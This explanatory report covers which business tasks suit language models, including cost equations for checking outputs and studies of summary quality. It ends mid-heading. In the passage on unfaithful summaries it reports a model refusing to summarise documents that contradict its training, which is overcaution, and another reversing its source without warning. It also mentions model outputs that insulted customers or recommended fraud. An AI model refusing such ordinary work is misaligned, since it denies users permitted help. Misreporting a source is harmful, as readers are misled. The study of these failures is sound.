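# Which business tasks suit general-purpose language models

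## What general-purpose language models do and how businesses use them

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Its developer trains it on a very large and broad collection of writing, and people can then instruct it to do many language tasks that it was not built specifically for. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, which runs ChatGPT. Companies use them to summarise documents, answer customers, draft letters, write software and, more recently, carry out office work with many steps.

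The results are very uneven, and much of the unevenness comes from how the models work. For example, an insurer might receive a letter from a policyholder whose kitchen ceiling collapsed after a pipe burst. Someone has to read the letter, summarise it for the claim file, write a reply, and file both letters.

### From input to text

The input consists of the instructions given to the model ("summarise this letter in five lines for a claims handler") and any documents that go with them. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes again. A five-line summary takes about a hundred rounds. Many newer models produce working text, which developers call reasoning, before the answer. They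 generate both in the same way, one token at a time.

The choice of each token usually involves chance. After "The policyholder reports that the ceiling", a model might give "collapsed" a probability of 0.6 and "fell" 0.3. Software that chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities will then write "fell" in about three runs out of ten, and each choice changes the probabilities of everything after it. Even if the most likely token were chosen 99% of the time at every step, a 200-token reply would consist entirely of most likely tokens only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). Most of the resulting differences are harmless changes in wording, but some are not, and a company that tries a model once on one letter sees only one of the possible replies.

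This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The answers are often right because training makes a model good at continuing a text in ways that fit, and true continuations often fit best. But if the letter doesn't include the date the pipe burst, "on the evening of 3 March" fits the sentence as well as the real date would, and the model writes it in the same assured prose. An unsupported statement, commonly called a hallucination, is something a model asserts that its source does not support. It may still be true. The pipe may have burst on 3 March, but the claims handler has no grounds for writing that in the file. The opposite fault is an omission, where the output leaves out something that matters in the source, such as a remark in the last paragraph that the flat below flooded too. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the summary shows the reader that something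 is missing.

### Retrieval, tools and agents

The letter alone is not enough to determine whether the policy covers burst pipes. The model's training text probably included many home insurance policies but not this customer's contract, so a model given only the letter will answer from what such contracts usually provide. The standard remedy is retrieval, which means finding relevant company documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Typically, the insurer's software has already split the policy documents into passages and indexed them. When the letter arrives, the software searches the index for passages close to it in wording or meaning and adds the best few to the input, with an instruction to answer from them. Retrieval does not change the model, and the quality of the search limits the quality of the reply. If the software fetches the 2022 edition of the policy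 terms but the customer holds the 2025 edition, the model may accurately report terms that do not apply to the customer.

A model on its own can only produce text, so it needs tool use to file the letter. The insurer's programmers give the model a list of operations in other software, such as looking up a claim number or saving a document, and the model can write a request for one of them in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then use the payment record for the last premium instead of producing a plausible guess. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) gives a similar example from sales, in which the model uses current records from a customer database and past proposals to prepare a response for a person to review. The company using the model decides which operations to list, so it can let the model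 look up payments but not make them.

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools. A claims manager might give one instruction, "deal with this morning's letters", and the agent would open each letter, retrieve the policy, check the payments, write and save a summary and a reply, and go on to the next letter. The software adds the result of each action to the model's input, and the model produces the next action, until its output marks the task as finished or the software stops it at a set limit. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* lists context, tools and persistence as things agents need for this. Mistakes carry forward, so if the agent opens the wrong customer's file at the second step, every later step will rely on that file.

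### Jobs, workflows and tasks

A task is a unit of work with an input and an output, such as summarising a claim letter. A workflow is the sequence of tasks, hand-offs and approvals that produces a business result, in this case everything from the letter's arrival to the settled claim. A job is the set of tasks one person does, usually drawn from several workflows.

A language model rarely suits a whole job. In MIT Sloan's *How to find the right business use cases for generative AI*, written when GPT-4 and Llama 3 were current, Professor Ramakrishnan uses his own occupation as an example. A US government database lists 25 tasks for a university professor. A model can do part of the work of preparing course materials or grading, but is little use for moderating a classroom discussion. Similarly, a claims handler reads letters, calms people on the telephone and negotiates with builders, so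 a business can't usefully answer whether AI can handle claims until it has divided the job into tasks. It then has to combine those tasks into jobs again. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles.

For each task, a company also has to decide whether a person will review the model's output before it takes effect. The model assists if a person decides what to do with each output, and the task is automated if the output takes effect before anyone sees it. For example, a model assists a claims handler by drafting a reply that the handler reads, corrects and sends. If the reply goes straight to the policyholder, the insurer has automated the task, and no employee can catch an error such as an invented date before the reply is sent. A workflow can combine the two, for example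 by filing every letter automatically but having a person approve every reply.

Most published statistics draw this line differently. In the June report of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document". The user may well read the translation before using it, which would make it assisting in the sense above. By Anthropic's definition, automated use was the less common kind on Claude.ai in November 2025, according to the index's January report (Anthropic, 2026). These figures measure how much people delegate, but not how often an output takes effect without anyone seeing it first.

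How much people delegate depends heavily on the product they use. In the June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

### What has changed since 2023

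Much of the best field evidence on business use concerns models from 2023 and 2024, when staff mostly pasted text into a chat window and copied out the answer. The standard version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, accepted about 8,000 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages, so staff had to split a long claim file into pieces. By 2025, several developers offered inputs of a million tokens. Agents reached ordinary offices even later. Anthropic reports that most use of Claude in mid-2025 was conversation, but that a year later sessions increasingly consisted of long agent tasks, with models able to work for hours on their own.

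OpenAI's business customers also moved quickly from chat to agents. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that large organisations buy, from January 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, ChatGPT and similar non-agent tools generated the vast majority of output. By June 2026, according to OpenAI, its agent Codex generated 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers. That share exaggerates how much people's working days have changed, because an agent produces far more text per task than a chat does.

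Businesses have also moved towards stronger models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. OpenAI's economists found that use tended to grow faster in departments where a new model had improved more on GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks. The correlation was weak (0.34), and with only 19 departments it could be chance.

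A 2023 experiment in which a model failed on a long document or a task with many steps is poor evidence of how a model from late 2026 would perform. Findings about people, such as how carefully they read a draft before sending it, are less likely to be out of date. Newer models also still write one token at a time and still produce unsupported statements.

### How many businesses use them, and for what

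The main official source on business use of AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to a large sample of businesses every two weeks. It covers all kinds of AI, including machine learning and voice recognition, not just language models. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. The rate then jumped to about 18%, mainly because the Bureau had changed the question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function.

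AI use has still grown under the new wording, but more steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate of use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the survey covering 21 September to 4 October. The rate differs widely by business size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys in the 22 October release and found a rate of 40.7% among businesses with 250 or more employees and 23.3% among those with one to four. The rate for the larger group was around 30% in February. The series may be about to break again, because on 19 October the Bureau, following an executive order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with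 "Super Intelligence".

Other surveys give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Part of the gap probably comes from which firms each survey counts. The Census rate gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank, and when the Bureau's researchers weighted firms by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%. Reported use can also be light. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Federal Reserve, 2026) reports that the share of American workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025.

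The best official account of which business functions use AI is *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Most used it in three functions or fewer, and two-thirds used it only to augment tasks. The paper lists writing, document analysis and information search as workers' most common uses of generative AI. It also reports that workers use AI in some firms that have not formally adopted it, so a company may be using language models without knowing it.

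OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records both show that writing is a common use. Chatterji and colleagues classified 8.7 million messages sent by 973 organisations about six months after each had bought ChatGPT Enterprise. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work. In Anthropic's June data, 20% of work conversations in chat and Cowork produced a document or report, 7% an email draft and 6% an analysis or summary. Each dataset covers only one supplier's customers, and OpenAI's are not typical firms. Among US public companies, the median buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-buyer.

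Agents do a different mix of work. Coding and operating computer systems make up nearly 75% of the messages that OpenAI's enterprise customers send to agents. OpenAI argues persuasively that software came first because a codebase gives an agent clear context and tests make its output easy to verify, whereas much office work is hard to specify and has no clear standard for a correct result. But office work is catching up. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions, in which about 33% went on chores such as merging scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, and 9% on software development. By OpenAI's count, weekly Codex users in legal departments grew 108-fold between February and the summer of 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering, though growth that large usually starts from a very small number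 of users.

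## How to judge whether a task suits a language model

Professor Ramakrishnan, who used his own job as an example of splitting work into tasks, recommends three steps. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs* (2025), he advises companies to break a process into tasks, test each task against what he calls the generative AI cost equation, and run a pilot with those that pass. It saves work to screen the tasks before costing them, because many fail for reasons that nobody needs a spreadsheet to see. The procedure is then:

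1. Split the workflow into tasks.
2. Score each task against the eight criteria below.
3. For the tasks that survive, compare the full cost of a person alone, a model alone, and a model whose output a person checks.
4. Choose between no model, assisting and automating, and try out the choice in a pilot.

How finely to split the work is a matter of judgement, but a good place to stop is a task with one output that someone could mark right or wrong, and whose mistakes are all about equally serious. "Answer the claim letter" is too coarse because, for the customer with the collapsed ceiling, it includes finding the right record, picking out the date and cause of the damage, deciding whether the policy covers it, calculating the payment, drafting the reply and sending it. A clumsy phrase in the draft does almost no harm, while a wrong decision on cover could cost thousands, so a single score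 for the whole task will be wrong for at least one of these steps.

### Eight criteria

The table gives each criterion with one task from an insurance company that passes and one that fails.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Language in and out: the task starts from text and ends in text | Summarising a policyholder's letter | Finding the leak behind the kitchen wall |
| Varied inputs: they differ too much for fixed rules | Working out from a rambling letter what the customer is claiming for | Calculating the payment from a known loss and the policy's limits |
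| Facts available: the input contains everything the answer depends on | Answering a question about cover with the customer's current policy attached | Deciding whether to honour a promise that a manager made by telephone |
| Tolerance for error: the business can live with some wrong outputs | Suggesting subject lines for a newsletter | Stating the last day on which a customer can appeal |
| Cheap checking: checking an output costs much less than producing it | Copying an invoice number from a scan, with the scan alongside | Condensing a 400-page claim file, where finding an omission means reading the file |
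| Reversible mistakes: someone can undo an error before it does harm | Filing a letter under a category that staff can change | Paying a claim into a foreign bank account |
| Enough volume: there are enough items to repay the cost of setting up | Sorting 3,000 letters a month | Writing one letter a year to the regulator |
| Weak baseline: the present method is slow, costly or error-prone | Answering weekend enquiries that now wait until Monday | Sending renewal notices that a template already fills in correctly |

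The scores shouldn't be added together, because a task that passes seven criteria but lacks the necessary facts is still a bad task for a model, and a better model won't help. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) prove a version of this in *Position*. Suppose two customers write identical letters about burst pipes, but only one has a policy that covers the damage. The correct replies differ, but a model that receives only the letters can't tell the customers apart, so it will be wrong some of the time however capable it is. Retrieval removes this limit if it fetches the right policy, but it can't fetch the promise made by telephone until somebody writes it down.

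Less extreme gaps in the instructions also hurt performance. In *GDPval*, the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions to leave out details such as where in the files to find a figure. The new instructions were on average 42% as long as the originals, and GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An employee who has spent years in the department fills such gaps without noticing, so they can easily score a task too generously on this criterion.

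When fixed rules are enough for a task, ordinary software is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. Singh and colleagues recommend using language models in rule-governed workflows mainly to extract facts from text, and leaving storage and calculation to conventional programs. That suits the insurance example, since a model can read the size of the loss in the letter and a formula can calculate the payment.

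A task may still suit a model if it tolerates few errors, its results are hard to check or its mistakes are hard to reverse, but each of these problems restricts how a company can use the model. Tolerance for error also depends on who bears the consequences. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership gives the first screening of job applicants' résumés as a task where mistakes create only limited risk. That may be true for the employer, who loses one marginal candidate and never finds out. But the candidate loses the chance of a job, and the employer may face a legal claim that it left out of its risk estimate.

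Ease of checking is the criterion companies most often skip, perhaps because it concerns their own staff and not the model. In *4 questions to ask before swapping out human labor for AI*, the economist John Horton makes it central, telling Vereckey that generative AI is worth the money when people can ask the right questions and easily evaluate the answers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking as more than the minutes someone spends reading, because the company remains liable for as long as an error goes undetected. Someone will notice a wrong telephone number in a reply within days, but a badly worded exclusion in a ten-year contract may go unnoticed until the ninth year.

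How often a task comes up matters mainly when a company has to build something for it, because the company then has a fixed cost to recover. A claims handler who writes a yearly letter to the regulator can still draft it in a chat product the company already pays for.

### Why intuition is a poor guide

The best-known experiment on the subject suggests that experienced professionals can't tell at a glance which tasks suit a model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. It covers 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of those below management level. They worked with GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

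The consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants (385) did 18 small tasks for a new product, ranging from brainstorming to analysis and persuasive writing. The other 373 had to solve a brand strategy case by combining a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 handled it badly, though it looked like ordinary consulting work.

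On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders also rated their work about 32% higher, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the top half, which is some evidence for the weak baseline criterion.

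The strategy case went the other way:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The groups with GPT-4 were faster and wrote more coherent answers, but they were wrong about twice as often. Training in how to write prompts didn't help and may have hurt, although with about 120 people per group, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. A manager who ranked the three groups by how well their answers read would have put the least accurate group first and the most accurate last.

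The researchers call the boundary between such tasks a jagged frontier because two tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it. They attribute the wrong answers to consultants relying too much on GPT-4, following its plausible analysis of the numbers and missing what was in the interviews. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers another explanation, that people with little at stake sensibly spend little time checking, and participants in an experiment may well have little at stake. The published data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

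The researchers chose this one case for its difficulty, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are, and a model from late 2026 might well solve it. The more durable finding is that the consultants, working on familiar material in their own field, didn't recognize whether the task was within the model's abilities.

### The cost equation

Ramakrishnan's equation, as MIT Sloan presents it, adds the costs of using the model, adapting it until it is accurate enough for the task, and detecting and fixing its errors. A company compares the sum with the cost of carrying on as before. Romero (2026), in *Generative AI Cost Equation*, writes this as an inequality and credits it to George Westerman, also of MIT. Romero considers the damage from undetected errors separately, as a final test that a project must pass. It is better to include that damage in the sum, because people also make errors that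 go undetected, and a test that only the model has to pass is biased against it.

Written out for a single item, such as one reply to one letter, the costs are:

- **Person alone:** H + e_h L
- **Model unchecked:** M + e_m L
- **Model checked:** M + V + e_m (cR + (1 − c)L)

The costs are H for the human work, M for running the model, V for checking its output, R for redoing an item, and L for an error that gets through. The person makes errors at the rate e_h and the model at the rate e_m. The catch rate, c, is the share of the model's errors that the check finds. When the model makes an error, the company pays R with probability c and L the rest of the time. Adapting the model is mostly a fixed cost, which the company divides by the number of items and adds to both of the model's lines.

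Suppose a reply takes $6 of a claims handler's time, the model costs 10 cents, a check costs $1.50 and redoing a bad reply costs $6. The handler gets 2% of replies wrong and the model 4%, and the check catches 70% of the model's errors. These figures are invented. If an error that gets through costs $50, the checked model costs 0.10 + 1.50 + 0.04 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 50), or $2.37 per reply. The other entries follow in the same way:

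| | An error costs $50 | An error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $7.00 | $106 |
| Model unchecked | $2.10 | $200 |
| Model checked | $2.37 | $62 |

Without a check, the same model with the same error rate is the cheapest option in one column and the most expensive in the other. Checking saves money when the errors it catches would have cost more than the check, or when e_m c (L − R) is greater than V. Here, the threshold is an error cost of about $60. The $50 case is close to that threshold, so an insurer with only a rough idea of its costs should probably check anyway, for an extra 27 cents.

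An insurer that can't organise a check has to compare the unchecked model with the handler instead. The model saves $5.90 per reply but lets through two more errors per hundred replies, so it costs less overall as long as an error costs less than $295. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends that studies of time savings report it. Readers can then compare it with what an error costs in their own business.

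If each error costs $5,000, the cheapest option depends on the catch rate. Below about 48%, the handler alone is cheapest. A check that misses half of the model's errors leaves errors in 2% of replies, which is no better than the handler's error rate without a model.

L has to be the average cost of an error, and a common mistake is to use the cost of a typical error instead. When experts graded the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer and recommending fraud. If 97 errors in 100 cost $20 each and the other three cost $10,000 each, the average is $319, and nearly all of it comes from the three. A company that looks at a few dozen ordinary mistakes will therefore set L far too low.

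Fixed costs can also change the result. If connecting the model to the claims system costs $20,000, the unchecked model in the $50 case has to handle about 4,100 replies to recover that cost. At 200 replies a month, that takes more than 20 months, and by then the insurer will probably want a different model.

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with real tasks. A GDPval task took professionals an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages, and reviewing a model's version took them 109 minutes ($86). In the simplest scenario, the professional reviews the model's work and does the whole task themselves unless that work is better than a human expert's. GPT-4o beat the expert 12.5% of the time, and using it this way cost about 11% more than not using a model. GPT-5 beat the expert 39% of the time and cut costs by about 15%, even though it was 474 times cheaper than the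 professional on running costs alone.

That scenario understates the models' benefit by counting work as good as the expert's as a failure, but overstates it by assuming that the reviewer catches every failure and by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Newer models will beat the expert more often, but the expert will still have to review their work. Lijo calculates that even a perfect model would make these professionals at most 3.6 times as fast if they kept reviewing every output at the same pace.

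### What determines the catch rate

Companies usually know roughly what an hour of work costs, and they can measure a model's error rate by having experts check a sample of its output. They rarely know what share of the errors their reviewers catch, and that share varies with how hard the reviewers decide to look.

Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute finds a smaller share of the original errors. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors and ten minutes catches 86%. Checking is worthwhile until another minute of it would save, on average, less than a minute of later work. If fixing an error now takes ten minutes and missing it causes ten hours of work later, checking is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

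Someone who checks in this way stops when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, whether the model was initially wrong 5% or 20% of the time. A better model therefore reduces checking and speeds up the work, but about 0.85% of the finished outputs still contain an error. Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85% or checking becomes easier. This result depends on people checking close to optimally and on Lijo's assumption about how quickly they find errors, and it holds only roughly under other assumptions. Still, it suggests that an insurer that wants fewer wrong replies may gain more from showing the relevant policy clause next to each draft than from buying a stronger model.

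People who trust a language model too much do worse than this. In Lijo's model, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once the missed errors cause problems. He also ran an experiment, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

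*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. The book adds that a company's capacity to review doesn't grow just because its agents produce more. If a model triples the number of drafts and the same two people approve them, V per draft will fall even if nobody intends it to, and c will fall with it.

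The person checking may also have different interests from the company. In the $5,000 case, a check saves the insurer an average of about $140 per reply, but the claims handler who does the checking pays none of the $5,000. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking, and who must redo the task after finding an error. A tiny change in the worker's skill at checking, or in the quality of the AI, can switch the worker's best choice from one option to another. Some workers in the paper's model switch to delegating with little or no checking, which harms the employer. Because this is a sensible choice for those workers, not a result of laziness or error, telling staff to be careful is unlikely to fix it. An employer can do more by making the check quicker and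 giving staff time for it.

### No model, assisting or automating

For most tasks, the choice is now fairly mechanical. If the task fails the criteria for language or available facts, or if a person or ordinary software is cheapest, the company should not use the model. If the unchecked model is cheapest even with a pessimistic error rate and a high cost per error, the company can automate the task. Otherwise, the model should assist, provided that someone has measured how many of its errors the check catches. One way to measure this is to plant errors in a sample of drafts.

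The tasks in the claim letter should be divided among ordinary software, a model and a claims handler. Software can look up the customer's record if the letter has a claim number. A model can sort the incoming mail with no one checking, because a misfiled letter usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time. It can also suggest whether the policy covers the damage and show the relevant clause, but the handler should decide. Software then calculates the payment with a formula. The model drafts the reply, and the handler approves it.

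The insurer can also send some replies automatically, such as those that only confirm receipt of a letter, and hold those that accept or refuse a claim for the handler. In terms of the equation, this splits one task with a wide range of L into two with narrower ranges, so the insurer can use its limited checking time on the replies where L is high. It can also lower L directly. If it holds payments for a day before they leave the account, staff have time to stop a wrong one with a telephone call, whereas before the mistake was irreversible.

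Assisting isn't automatically the cautious option. GPT-4 only assisted the consultants on the strategy case, and they still did worse than colleagues without it.

### Do the criteria expire?

Models improve so quickly that any list of suitable tasks is likely to look foolish within a few years, and there is a precedent. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, published eight criteria for tasks that suited the machine learning of the time, which mostly meant systems that learned one task from labelled examples. A suitable task had:

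- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large digital data sets of examples
- clear feedback, with definable goals and measures
- no long chains of reasoning that relied on background knowledge or common sense
- no need for a detailed explanation of each decision
- tolerance for error
- a pattern that didn't change quickly
- no need for dexterity or mobility

By these criteria, a machine could help lawyers sort documents for a case but would struggle to develop a legal strategy.

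Some criteria on the list clearly no longer apply. A company no longer needs thousands of labelled examples before a model can sort its letters, because a paragraph of instructions is often enough. Long chains of reasoning are now routine for models that work for hours on their own. Rapid change is less of an obstacle when a model can retrieve this week's policy terms. But clear goals and tolerance for error matter as much as they did in 2017, because they depend on the business rather than on what the technology can do.

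In the cost equation, better models lower e_m, and competition lowers M. The price matters less than people tend to think. If the model in the example were free, a checked reply would cost $2.27 instead of $2.37. The error rate matters a great deal. If it fell from 4% to 0.4%, skipping the check would be cheapest for errors that cost up to about $540, up from $60, and many tasks would move from assisting to automating. For errors that cost $5,000, though, the insurer should still check until the model is wrong less than about once in 2,300 replies, and showing that would take thousands of checked replies.

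People may also check a model's work less carefully as the model improves. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but checkers catch only 40% of errors instead of 70%, then 1.2% of replies still go out with an error. Huang and colleagues find that a better model can even leave an employer worse off, if it leads workers to delegate without enough checking.

Improving the model does not change the consequences of a wrong reply once it has been sent. If the letter contains a promise to pay for a new kitchen, the customer will hold the insurer to it, whether a person or a model wrote it, and a manager at the insurer will have to answer for it. Laws, contracts and safeguards such as the one-day delay on payments can change those consequences, but their timing does not depend on improvements in the model.

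Ramakrishnan recommends periodically returning to tasks that failed the equation, as a newer model can change the result. In GDPval, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, released little more than a year later, turned a loss into a saving. Recording why each task failed helps in deciding when to retest it. A task that failed because the model made too many mistakes is worth retesting with every major release, but one that failed because only a manager knows the facts can wait until someone has written them down.

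## Summarising documents and extracting information from them

Summarising easily meets most of the eight criteria. The input and output are both text, every document is different, and the document supplies the facts the model needs. It tends to fail the criterion that output should be easy to check, because finding an omission means reading the document, after which the reader no longer needs the summary.

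How much this matters depends on the task, and companies often treat three tasks as one. In summarising, the model condenses a document and selects what to keep. In extraction, it copies facts, such as a policy number or the date of the damage, into predefined fields. In question answering, an employee asks something like "do we cover burst pipes in an empty house?", and the model answers from retrieved passages.

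### Three kinds of error

Besides unsupported statements and omissions, a model can produce distortions, where the output includes something from the source but changes it. The table gives an insurer's examples of each.

| Task | Unsupported statement | Distortion | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a claim letter | A date for the burst pipe that the letter never gives | "It may have been the pipe" becomes "the pipe burst" | No mention of the flooded flat below |
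| Extracting fields | An invented policy number | $1,450 becomes $1,540 | An empty field, although the letter has the fact |
| Answering staff questions | A rule that none of the passages contain | A limit of 60 days becomes 30 days | The general rule without its exception |

An employee can catch an unsupported statement by searching the source for it. This is slow in a long document, but much quicker if each statement links to the passage it is based on. Links help even more with distortions, because the employee only has to compare two sentences. They don't help with omissions, because a point missing from the summary has no statement to link from.

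Choosing the fields before extraction makes omissions easier to notice, because they usually show up as empty fields. Omissions are hardest to notice in question answering. Someone who asks about company policy may not know that the missing document exists, whereas someone who gets a bad summary of a letter still has the letter to check.

### How model summaries compare with people's

People who doubt that models can summarise still cite a trial by Australia's securities regulator, ASIC. It ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's account in interest.co.nz. Amazon's cloud business conducted the trial for ASIC, using submissions to an inquiry. Ten ASIC staff did the same task as the model, and reviewers who didn't know AI was involved scored the human summaries at 81% and the model's at 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.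 The model was especially bad at finding references to ASIC in long documents. Riotact (2024) quotes the trial report's conclusion that the model's summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts.

The trial used Llama2-70B, which could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, so the result is poor evidence about 2026 models. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that ASIC expected later models to do better.

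Later models write much better summaries, but good human summaries are still better. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five collections of documents that came with human summaries. For each document, three crowd workers ranked the human summary and the five model summaries, which were unlabelled and in random order. They also rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness to the source, coherence and conciseness.

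The human summary beat the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. A manager who judges summaries by how well they read will therefore tend to favour the models despite their lower scores on informativeness and faithfulness, much as in the consultants' strategy case. When the researchers repeated the test with newly written human summaries, which could not have been in any model's training data, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew.

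The models also kept closer to the order of the source and condensed it less. That is a drawback in an office, where people tend to want the important point first, wherever it appears in the document.

It is less clear how much of the human writers' lead would carry over to office work. The five collections consist of Chinese fiction, popular science, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union legal texts. None of them resembles a claim letter or a sales meeting, and Liu and colleagues list conversations and clinical notes among the material they did not test. The human writers included professionals and subject experts, whose summaries were good enough to be included in research datasets. In an office, the alternative to a model's summary is more often a few hurried lines or no summary at all. The results show that the models have room to improve, but an insurer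 can't conclude from them that its own staff, when short of time, would write better summaries than a model.

The human lead on faithfulness also depends on whether facts from outside the source document count as faithful. Science writers add background to help readers, and Liu and colleagues gave them credit for additions that outside sources confirmed. When the researchers accepted only the source document as evidence, the human summaries of science scored below the models' average. An insurer would normally use this stricter test, because a claims handler could mistake a true general statement about burst pipes for something the customer wrote.

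### Added and altered facts

Unsupported statements get most of the attention, partly because software can count them. The software company Vectara publishes a hallucination leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they produce such statements. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the current version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Rates were higher for long and complex articles.

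These are 2025 models, so the figures are out of date. The ranking also doesn't count omissions, and testing newer models won't fix that. A model that copied two safe sentences from every article would rank first. Vectara also sells the detector used for the count. The ranking is useful for comparing models on this one fault, but a bad way to choose a model for summarising.

Telling a model to use only the source is sensible but not sufficient. Vectara's instructions already include this rule, as did those in *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026). That study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One person scored 51 of the outputs from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, while accurate reporting of statistical claims averaged 2.73.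 Another reader might have scored the outputs differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a low score.

Models can also distort a document when it contradicts what they learned in training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with the models' training in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for about 99% of the agreeing documents but only 67% of the contradicting ones. On sensitive topics it refused to summarise nearly half of the contradicting documents, which a reader would at least notice. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reported the opposite of the source without any warning for 47% of the contradicting documents on such topics.

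The researchers designed these documents to provoke the problem, for instance by presenting health misinformation as the conclusion of a large study, so the rates would be far lower on ordinary correspondence. Businesses are most likely to run into it with complaints and incident reports, where the summary has to record what somebody alleges whether or not it is true. Asking the models to reason first made the problem worse for several of them, and instructing them to report faithfully didn't solve it.

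### What goes wrong in clinical notes

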